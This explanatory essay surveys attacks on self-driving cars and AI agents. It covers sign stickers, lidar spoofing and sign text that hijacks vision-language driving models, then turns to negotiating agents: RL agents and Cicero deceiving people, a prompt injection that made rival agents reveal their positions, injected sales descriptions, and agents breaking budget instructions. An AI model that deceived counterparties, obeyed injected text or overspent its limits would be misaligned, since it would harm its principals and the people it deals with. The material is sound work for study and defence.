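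In July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, and they all ordered a Waymo at once. KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025), citing Walz's own post, reports that the cars arrived and nobody got in. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist (2025), so the prank cost about $250. Waymo responded by disabling rides until the next morning, according to Fortune (2026), but only in the immediate area, according to Bedigan (2025).

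Walz called it a DDoS (distributed denial of service), an attack that floods a system with more requests than it can handle. Each car responded to a ride request that looked genuine. The trouble came from sending so many cars to one place, not from any flaw in the driving. A better driving policy might have helped the cars leave the street, but keeping them from going there would have required a change to the dispatch system.

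Waymos have also blocked streets without any attacker. Fortune (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service. Because the fleet shares software, a condition that the software handles badly can stop many cars at once, whereas a cone stops one.

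### Cars that did not stop

Cones have immobilised cars in Denver, but Waymo cannot solve the problem simply by making its cars less cautious, because they also drive through cones when they should stop or turn off. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Elliot Slade said that his Waymo went through the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 in May 2026 and then sped up, with police following. Failures of this kind later kept Waymo off the freeways.

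An impostor could also exploit the fact that robotaxis have to obey people directing traffic. In November 2026, Waymo announced a recall over intersections where police or other emergency workers control traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed a real officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer.

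### Stickers on stop signs

Research on deceiving self-driving cars, rather than blocking them, has focused on signs. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers could make a neural network misread a stop sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, lists later variants, including one that uses only shadows. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system under real driving conditions, although the researchers had only black-box access.

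A result on one car may not hold for others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from top-selling US brands. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, including one from Eykholt's group, that aim to hide a sign from the car's camera. The cars' networks were secret, so the team designed the stickers to fool two public networks and tested whether they also fooled the cars. They drove each car towards a stop sign or a 25 mph sign at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, three times for every combination of car, sign and sticker.

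The car recognised the sign on all three runs in 28 of the 30 combinations. It missed the sign on every run in the other two, which both involved the same car and a stop sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks carried over from one network to another.

The team suspects that memory explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments, and the attack works at each with probability p, independently of the others. Then

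chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of showing a fake one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, a sticker that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign at all ten in only 35% of approaches. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each moment works at least once in 65% of approaches. Successive camera images are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the difference. When Wang and colleagues allowed for memory in their analysis, the success rates of some attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

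Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because every sticker failed against the one car without it, and the car that missed the stop sign had it. The test also defined success narrowly. It used driver-assistance systems with a human at the wheel, and an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. A robotaxi that carries a detailed map can also use the map to locate a permanent stop sign.

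An attacker can project a fake sign and leave nothing behind. Ben Nassi and colleagues studied such projections in 2020 and called them "phantoms". *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a projector made a vehicle accept fake traffic signs as real. A driving system with memory would be more vulnerable, since a sign that appeared for a second could affect the car for much longer. Lidar would detect no signpost behind a projection, but many ordinary cars have no lidar.

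### Roadside text that a driving model obeys

Some driving systems now include a vision-language model, as Waymo's does, to interpret unusual scenes. These models can read, so a sign can give them an instruction as well as mislead them about what is there. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, call this command hijacking. (*Fake news fed to trading agents exploits the same ability to read, with no camera involved.*)

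Their driving test used DriveLM, a research system that gives a vision-language model six camera views, asks it questions about the scene, and then asks what the car should do. They ran it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and with InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose weights are public. The images came from recorded city driving, and the team picked scenes in which a wrong command could cause a collision. A search program chose a sign's wording and colours by trying options and checking the model's answers. The team then added the sign to images that the search had not used.

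If I_i is one of n images with the sign in it and y_i is the command the attacker wants, the success rate is

(1/n) · Σ 1[f(I_i) = y_i]

where f(I_i) is the model's command and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. The researchers also measured how often the model gave that command with no sign present, since it sometimes makes the same mistake unprompted.

In a second test, they parked one small robot car in front of another, so that the correct command was to stop. They attached a printed sign to the parked car or placed the sign to one side, and photographed the scene under varying light.

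| Test | Model | Attacker's command, no sign | Attacker's command, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, street images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, street images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the parked car | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the parked car | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

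The sign had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on InternVL2.5, which gave the attacker's command in a third of the street scenes even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to hijack because it is better at reading text. In one robot-car example, GPT-4o correctly detected the obstacle and output a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still instructed the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe.

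These percentages count commands, mostly about still images. No car moved in the DriveLM test, so the model did not see the pedestrians again from closer up. The attacker also knew the developers' instructions to the model. In DriveLM the model's answer decides what the car does, whereas in a Waymo it is one of several inputs, and a separate layer can reject a path that leads into a detected obstacle. That layer would help less against a sign that sent the car down a clear but wrong street.

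CHAI's signs contain readable words, so a passer-by might notice one and remove it. The attack also worked with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer bystanders in an English-speaking city would understand. Printed patterns without words are a separate threat, which *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists as a major concern for the same kind of model.

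Burbano and colleagues suggest several defences but did not test them. Filtering out all text would also remove text that a vision-language model is there to read, such as a handwritten detour sign. Requiring proof of identity works for a household device with a few known users, but no one can know in advance who will direct a car around an accident. The researchers conclude that the system has to check whether an instruction makes sense in the situation. Waymo's recall over hand signals suggests that this is hard even when the instruction is genuine.

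### Lasers aimed at the lidar

Lidar spoofing falls between direct and indirect attacks, because the attacker stands outside the car but falsifies what its sensor measures. The attacker fires laser pulses that the lidar registers as reflections of its own. These pulses can remove an obstacle from the lidar data so that the road appears empty, whereas a parked truck that hides an obstacle is still visible itself. Spoofing takes special equipment and knowledge of the sensor, so ordinary road users can't do it.

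Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, studied how to make a car's perception software detect a fake obstacle about 5 metres ahead. They tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and assumed full access to its neural network. Copying earlier spoofing methods never produced an obstacle that the network detected, but designing the false lidar points around the network's weaknesses worked about 75% of the time. In Apollo's simulator, running on recorded driving data, the fake obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept a stopped car from leaving when its light turned green, much as a traffic cone costing a few dollars can.

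Later work, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), tested attacks on moving cars. The team built a roadside device that could track a car's lidar from 110 metres away. When a car travelled at 60 km/h, the device hid an obstacle from it at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the team gives as the braking distance at that speed. The team also made a vehicle running Autoware, another open-source driving system, crash into a mock car. That test took place on a private road at 5 km/h, so the experiments did not demonstrate a crash at high speed.

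Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern, which defeats many older attacks. Sato and colleagues got around the marking on the sensors they tested by using partial knowledge of how each one scans. Other researchers still regard such attacks as difficult. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that spoofing requires precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor, which are hard to maintain against a moving vehicle.

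Spoofing can also make a car misjudge its own position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) attacked software that locates a vehicle by matching successive lidar scans. They found that false points which change over time worked even in cities, where earlier attacks often failed. Their defence compares the lidar result with readings from motion sensors inside the vehicle, which an outside laser cannot reach. It detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

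Whether a false lidar reading leads to a crash depends on the car's other systems. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces the steps from each attack to its consequences. In its analysis, hiding an object leads to a collision only if the car relies mainly on lidar when its sensors disagree and the attacker keeps up the deception at close range. Waymo's cameras and radar would still detect a car missing from the lidar data, but the company has not published how its software resolves such conflicts.

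## Negotiating agents and what a counterparty can say to them

A hostile counterparty writes about half of the conversation in a negotiation, a much larger share of the agent's input than a roadside sign is of a self-driving car's. The 2019 claim that RL "has been applied" in negotiation was based on a Facebook research project. Companies now use software to negotiate with suppliers, but there is little evidence that it learned to bargain through RL.

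### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In the Facebook task, two players see the same five to seven items and negotiate in writing over who gets which. Each player's private values for the items add up to 10. If the players can't agree, or record different versions of the deal, both score zero.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between online workers and trained a network to predict them word by word, given one player's private values. The resulting imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team then had one copy of it bargain with a second copy and used RL to adjust only the first. Each word that the first copy had written received credit or blame of

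γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

where r is its score in that dialogue, μ is its average score so far, t is the word's position and T is the length of the dialogue. With γ at 0.95, words near the end counted most.

The second copy stayed fixed because, when both agents learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The agents were rewarded for good deals, whether or not a person would understand their words. After every four RL updates, the team also made one update on the human dialogues.

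Some of the agents could also plan. Before replying, they drafted 10 possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation after each, which the team called rollouts, and sent the message with the best average result. The scores in tests against online workers were as follows.

| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Dialogues ending in a deal | Agent's average score when there was a deal |
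|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| RL | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| RL and rollouts | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues conclude that RL agents outperformed the imitator when negotiating with people, but this is true only of the deals they closed. If failed negotiations count as zero, the imitator scored slightly higher than both RL agents, and the highest-scoring agent planned ahead without any RL.

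The agent with both RL and rollouts did much better against the imitator, averaging 8.3 points and reaching a deal 94% of the time. It often rephrased the same demand, which worked on the imitator, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. Like the Go attackers, the RL agents had practised against one fixed opponent, and much of what they learned was how to beat that opponent.

### Feigned interest

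The agents also asked for items worth nothing to them and later "conceded" them. In one dialogue, an agent that valued only the two hats first demanded everything except the ball, then settled for the hats. It scored a perfect 10, while its human partner scored 6.

A small example shows how this tactic can pay. Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball, with these values per item:

| | Book | Hat | Ball |
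|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Player B | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If both are honest, A takes the hats for 6 points and B takes everything else for 8. But A could pretend to want the books badly, though they are worth very little to it, and give them up only in return for the ball. A would then end with the hats and the ball, worth 7, and B with the books, worth 6.

B can't easily detect this, because A's values are private. An outside observer would also have trouble, because both splits are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other split would raise one player's score without lowering the other's. Lewis's team used Pareto optimality to measure how efficient the deals were, and the honest and dishonest deals score the same on that measure.

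The team says its agents learned to deceive without being designed to. The human dialogues were generally honest, so the imitator would seldom produce a deceptive message, but training and planning for a high score could favour one. However, the team gives only examples, with no count of how often each agent deceived. The agents may also have learned some of this behaviour from the human dialogues, since people too open negotiations by asking for too much.

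### Cicero's plans and promises

Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Before each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all move at once. Nobody has to keep a promise, but players need allies because one player's army can support another's attack.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a system that separates planning from writing. Cicero uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will do, then picks its own best move in response. It then forms an "intent", a set of planned moves for itself and the player it is writing to. For the other player, it chooses whichever likely move would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion weights turns the intent into a message, and filters discard nonsensical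 or strategically harmful messages. Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message.

Cicero uses RL in its planning. It learned to value positions by self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. As in driving, pure self-play can teach habits that people don't share. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy without dialogue, but played poorly in games with several people.

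Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's team tried to make Cicero largely honest. Its messages about the current turn are based on the move it plans to make when it writes them. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examine the game transcripts and argue that Cicero deceived people anyway. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed the promise. In another game, it explained a 10-minute outage by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

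Cicero's design allows false promises despite the honesty rule. A promise can be accurate when Cicero makes it and become false when the plan changes. Park and colleagues reject that explanation for the North Sea promise, because Cicero had already arranged the attack. But the honesty rule covers only the current turn. The intents for later turns come from a model that imitates human players, so a promise about the future may reflect what a person would typically do rather than what Cicero will do. In either case, England formed a false belief that helped Cicero, and Park and colleagues argue that this effect is what matters for managing the risk.

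In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players but had difficulty with deception and persuasion, so the researchers attribute its success to strategy.

Honesty can also give an opponent an advantage. Bakhtin's team warns that Cicero could reveal which territory it is about to attack, and some of its filters exist to limit such leaks. Cicero also bases its predictions partly on what people tell it, so a convincing liar could change its moves.

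### Software that bargains for Walmart

Pactum makes the best-known commercial negotiating agent. It negotiates with suppliers whose contracts are too small to get much attention from a large company's buyers (Fortune, 2021). Walmart first tried it on vendors of low-volume, niche products. By July 2026, Walmart was using it at scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026).

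FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites Pactum's own figures of 2,000 simultaneous supplier negotiations and average savings of 3%. It also reports that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

According to Chain Store Age, Pactum's analysts first map a "value function" for a set of negotiations, and a chatbot then conducts them. People work out this function beforehand, whereas in RL a value function is an estimate of future reward that the software learns by trial. An interview in the June 2026 issue of Procurement Magazine describes Pactum as negotiating within defined rules, with strategic suppliers and major contracts left to human judgment. None of this requires RL, so although Pactum may use RL somewhere, its success is weak evidence for the 2019 claim.

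### Agents that bargain for individuals

Language models can also bargain for individuals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which the company's Claude models traded its employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 people about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent received a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with the people they represented, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the actual goods.

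Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run was binding. In two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

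People with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. The participants were colleagues in a friendly market, so the experiment doesn't show what a hostile counterparty could do. Anthropic warns that such a party might trick agents into revealing information or taking unwanted actions.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning

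Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then train it further, partly by RL, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. This training seldom includes bargaining, so a model that negotiates has usually been trained by RL but not rewarded for making good deals.

Researchers have begun to add such a reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer model with 30 billion parameters by having it bargain with a language-model seller over real products. A program can check the outcome of a price negotiation, so training needs no human judges. The buyer bargained naively at first, then learned to open with very low offers. This led to a period of deadlock, after which it learned to persuade. By the end of training,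 it got better prices than models more than ten times its size and remained effective against hostile sellers it had not trained with.

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) trained a seller agent to bargain with several buyers using a limited number of messages. The agent had to find the buyer who would pay most while leaving enough messages to bargain with that buyer. It learned to probe buyers and to anchor, which means naming a price early so that the rest of the discussion stays close to it. It earned substantially more than frontier models.

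RL may make a bargaining agent harder to pressure, but the same training could produce one that specialises in exploiting a widely used model. Hard bargaining and an attack can look similar. A low opening offer is a normal tactic, even if an agent learned it through RL, but impersonating the other agent's owner is an attack.

### What the other side can write

At turn t, a bargaining agent's observation is roughly

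o_t = (g, m₁, v₁, m₂, v₂, …, m_t)

where g holds its private instructions, the m's are the counterparty's messages and the v's are its own replies. The attacker writes every m, and so nearly all the new text that the victim reads. It also influences the v's, because the victim is answering it.

The attacker can't edit g, which holds the item values and the spending limit. It also can't change the rules for making a deal binding or moving money.

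This boundary is less secure than it looks in language models, which receive g and the m's as one stream of text and have to distinguish the instructions from the rest. In a prompt injection, the attacker writes a message that looks like an instruction from the owner or the system, and the model may follow it even though the original instructions remain in place. The attack is still indirect, since the attacker only sent a message, but it can have much the same effect as editing g.

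Attacks are also cheaper and safer here than on the road, because a message costs almost nothing and puts nobody in danger. If the victim runs on a model that anyone can rent, the attacker can practise on that model privately for as long as it likes, although it won't know the victim's exact instructions. The attacker stands to gain a better price. But bargaining is a general-sum game in which both sides lose if the deal collapses, so an attacker that demands too much may get nothing.

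### Making an agent reveal its position

The largest test of such tactics was a competition run by researchers at MIT and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a bargaining agent. Every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with all the others over a chair, a flat and a job, in about 120,000 negotiations overall.

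The entry that claimed the most value for itself, Inject+Voss, used a prompt injection to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever that agent then proposed something worse for Inject+Voss than the terms it had revealed it would accept, Inject+Voss replied "how am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation author Chris Voss. The entry's creator reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation software to large corporations.

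Inject+Voss did not win overall because the ranking also counted the other agent's satisfaction, on which it finished in the bottom 4th percentile. Low satisfaction would matter little to someone buying once from a stranger's chatbot, but more to a retailer that has to deal with the same supplier next year. Satisfaction ratings from agents and from people were moderately correlated (r = 0.54), so a human counterparty might well resent the tactic too.

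The agent with the best combined score prepared in detail before each negotiation and had safeguards against revealing that preparation to its counterparts. Even with these safeguards, it reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in those deals, while dominant agents claimed more. All of these results come from one fairly small model playing against itself. They show that the attack can work, but the success rate on a stronger model could be quite different.

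Knowing the other side's preferences may also be of limited use. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about what their counterparts valued. The agents understood it early, but it did not reliably get them better deals. The opening offers largely determined the final agreement. Inject+Voss may have profited from the leak because its author had told it exactly what to do with the information. A counterparty could also gain an advantage just by opening with an extreme offer, without a leak or a trick.

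### Sales descriptions written for machines

A seller can try to influence a buying agent before any haggling begins. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market built at Microsoft, assistant agents order food or hire contractors for customers, and service agents answer for the businesses. A customer's utility from a purchase is

U = V · F − P

where P is the price and V is what meeting the whole request is worth. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The team set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer who pays an average $20 to a suitable restaurant therefore gains $20, and one whose agent pays $20 to an unsuitable restaurant loses $20.

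The researchers gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. One version listed fake awards, another included made-up reviews, and a third warned of food poisoning at competitors. Two more contained prompt injections, and the stronger one announced an emergency and told agents not to contact other restaurants.

Susceptibility to manipulation differed sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost none. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injections often redirected all payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

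Resisting these descriptions is only a first test because they were fixed, while the attackers in the Go experiments kept changing their play until something worked. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which presents AgenticPay, a benchmark for negotiating agents, also found basic robustness to obvious contract exploitation and calls for more study of attackers that adapt.

Even the models that resisted lies favored the business that answered first, so an honest seller can gain more by answering faster than by lowering its price. When several businesses sent proposals, the agents accepted the first one in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although it was 4.5-fold in their mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors (60% against 13.3% for the third proposal).

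Customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. A dishonest seller might try to exploit this by filling the results with irrelevant listings, though the team didn't test that.

### Overspending without an attacker

Some agents lose their owners' money even when the other side is bargaining normally. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers told buyers never to exceed the budget and sellers never to sell below cost. The table shows how often each model broke these rules.

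| Model | As buyer, exceeded the budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These models are all old by now, and the worst of them were already weak in 2025. But even among the better ones, skill at bargaining did not guarantee that a model stayed within its budget. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest negotiator overall, yet it exceeded its budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did. The averages also don't show that all the overspending came from buyers whose budgets were below the retail price.

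Buyers whose budgets exceeded the list price sometimes overpaid. In some dialogues the seller asked for the budget early, and the buyer disclosed it despite an instruction not to unless necessary. The seller then quoted a price close to the budget and the buyer accepted. With a budget of $1,200, for example, a buyer could pay nearly that much for a product listed at $1,000 without breaking its budget limit. The newer GPT models and both DeepSeek models never overpaid in this way. Buyers in general still bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points lower at the highest budgets than at the lowest.

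Compared with a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers also paid about 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as a loss of profit, but their figures compare prices. The percentage loss of profit would be larger, because the seller's costs don't fall with the price.

### Messages that change nothing else

A counterparty's message normally carries some information, such as an offer. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) asked how much harm an attacker could do with messages that have no bearing on the task. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for free, nonbinding messages.

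Their attacker sees the state s of the environment and appends a message m = f(s) to the victim's observation. The victim still sees s in full. The message affects neither what happens next nor the reward:

P(s′ | s, m, a) = P(s′ | s, m′, a) and R(s, m, a) = R(s, m′, a)

for any two messages m and m′. The attacker can't see the victim's actions or weights, and f stays the same throughout the victim's training.

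The attack provably has no effect on a victim that stores its policy as a table with a separate entry for every combination of state and message, as long as the entries start out the same for every message. Each state always arrives with the same message, so the message only adds a label to the state, and changing the labels doesn't change what the victim learns.

A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so a change that improves its response to one state can worsen its response to another. Lu's team found that the attacker's messages could make this interference much worse. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, what the victim learned from the early part of an episode conflicted with what it needed later. Victims under attack scored far lower during training than victims that received random messages or zeros. When the team reversed the attacker's goal, the same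 method produced messages that helped the victim learn faster.

The attacker could also use messages during training to gain control of the victim later. In one simulation, the attacker sent messages to a robot arm while it learned to reach for a blue circle. After training, new messages steered the arm to a yellow circle of the attacker's choosing, even though the attacker had never practised against that particular arm.

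To find a good f, though, the researchers trained more than eight million other victims from scratch in the cart task. That took only two hours on four data-centre graphics processors because the task is tiny. Nobody could do the same with a large language model. The attacker also has to be present while the victim is learning, so a frozen negotiating agent would be safe from this attack. The risk would return if a company retrained its agent on records of past negotiations, but each counterparty would have written only a small part of that training data, whereas Lu's attacker added a message to every observation.

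Lu and colleagues suggest removing inputs that an outsider could control and that the task doesn't need. That is harder in a negotiation, because the offer arrives in the same message as everything else the counterparty writes. A company could have counterparties enter prices and terms in fixed fields and pass only those to the agent. This would stop most manipulation by text, but the agent would also lose the explanations and unusual proposals that make a language model useful.

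### Limits that no message can change

Zhu's results show that telling a model not to exceed its budget is a weak safeguard. A stronger one is to have ordinary software check each payment against the limit before it goes through, because a counterparty can't persuade that software. If the model agrees to pay $1,300 and the limit is $1,200, the software blocks the payment.

*Organizational Control Layer* (2026) tests a system of this kind on a seller agent, using 50 simulated buyers with hostile tactics. The system's intercept rate was 94% when the seller ran on GPT-5.4, 82% with Gemini 3.1 and 60% with Qwen 3.5. According to the paper, detection depends partly on recognisable patterns in what the agent proposes, and indirect wording may slip past. It is therefore safest to enforce a price limit on the order or payment itself, where the final price is a number and a simple comparison with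 the limit should never miss.

An agent with a hard price limit can still lose money. If a buyer could have had an item for $900 and its limit is $1,200, an attacker can make it overpay by up to $300 without breaching the limit. The same paper warns, though it didn't test this, that a buyer who works out a seller's price floor could hold every offer at that level.

Finding the limit might not take long. Suppose the attacker knows that it lies somewhere in a range of width W and can tell whether each trial price passes the check. By always trying the middle of the remaining range, it narrows the range after k trials to

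W / 2ᵏ

By halving the range with each trial, a counterparty could narrow the agent's price limit from a $1,000 range to about $1 in ten trials. If the software replaces a forbidden price with the nearest permitted one, a single absurd offer could reveal the limit at once. Ending the negotiation after a few failures, without explaining why, would be safer. Keeping the limit out of the model's instructions would also help, because the model couldn't then disclose it.

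Payment systems could enforce such limits across companies. Bansal and colleagues mention Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses cryptographically signed "mandates" and was developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. A counterparty can't forge a signature by writing a persuasive message. However, the signature shows only that the owner authorised the purchase, which may still be a bad one.

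Human approval can catch some of the remaining problems. Bansal's team recommends that agents assist people with high-stakes transactions instead of replacing them, and Anthropic notes that its market, which ran without human sign-off, was not a model for real use. A person asked to approve the second snowboard would have refused. But participants in that market saw nothing unfair in deals that cost them a few dollars more than a better agent would have paid, so approval is a poor defence against small losses repeated many times. Approval also takes up time that the software is meant to save. Walmart's buyers had no time to negotiate with thousands of small suppliers, and they would hardly have time to check every deal.

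## Trade execution algorithms at JPMorgan and RBC

Trading software makes many decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. JPMorgan's LOXM was the only commercial product the 2019 paper cited, and the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) has since launched another. At both banks, the client decides what to buy or sell, and the RL agent determines how to execute the trade.

### Buying a large block without raising the price

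Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares. If its broker buys them all at once, the extra demand pushes up the price, which traders call market impact. Buying slowly reduces the impact, but the price may rise for some other reason in the meantime. Bacoyannis, Glukhov and three JPMorgan colleagues (2018) explain in *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* that the best speed depends on how the client weighs these two risks. An execution algorithm splits the large "parent" order into small "child" orders and decides the size, price and timing of each.

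Clients judge the result against a benchmark. One common choice is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the market over the period:

VWAP = Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ qᵢ

where qᵢ shares changed hands at price pᵢ. If 300 shares trade at $10.00 and 100 at $10.20, the VWAP is $10.05. A buyer who paid $10.07 on average has a slippage of 2 cents, meaning that they did 2 cents worse than the benchmark. Another choice is the arrival price, the market price when the order reached the broker. If that was $10.00, the same buyer has a slippage of 7 cents.

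### How a limit order book works

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a public list of unfilled buy and sell orders. A limit order gives a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept. The spread is the gap between the two, and their average, the mid-price, serves as the current price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately with the best-priced orders on the other side.

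In an example from RBC Borealis' *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, sellers are offering 500 shares at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. A buyer enters a limit order for 1,750 shares at up to 166.01. The buyer gets those 750 shares immediately, and the remaining 1,000 stay in the order book as the new highest bid. The ask rises to 166.02, so the next buyer has to pay more. Everyone can also see that somebody wants another 1,000 shares.

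Orders at the same price usually form a queue in which the oldest order trades first. A buyer who waits in the queue may get a better price than one who pays the ask, but their order may never trade.

The order book also contains clues about where the price is going. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, note that the mid-price is more likely to rise next when more volume is waiting to buy than to sell. An execution algorithm can use such clues, and other traders can try to fake them by placing orders.

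### Execution as a reinforcement learning problem

Cheridito and Weiss consider an algorithm that must sell M lots (units of an asset) before a deadline. At each step it observes public data, such as the bid, the ask, the volume waiting at each price, and recent orders and cancellations. It also has private data, including the time left, the number of lots still to sell, and the positions of its own orders in the queues.

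The action is a list of fractions that add up to 1. They set how much of the remaining stock to sell at once, how much to offer at each of several prices and how much to hold back. With five lots left, for example, the algorithm might sell two immediately and offer one at each of three prices. The reward at each step is

r = (cash received − lots sold × initial bid) / M

If the initial bid was 100 and the algorithm sells 20 of its 100 lots at 99.50, the reward is −0.1. Over the whole order, the rewards add up to the average price received minus the initial bid, a measure of slippage against the arrival price. At the deadline, the algorithm has to sell any remaining lots by market order, whatever the price.

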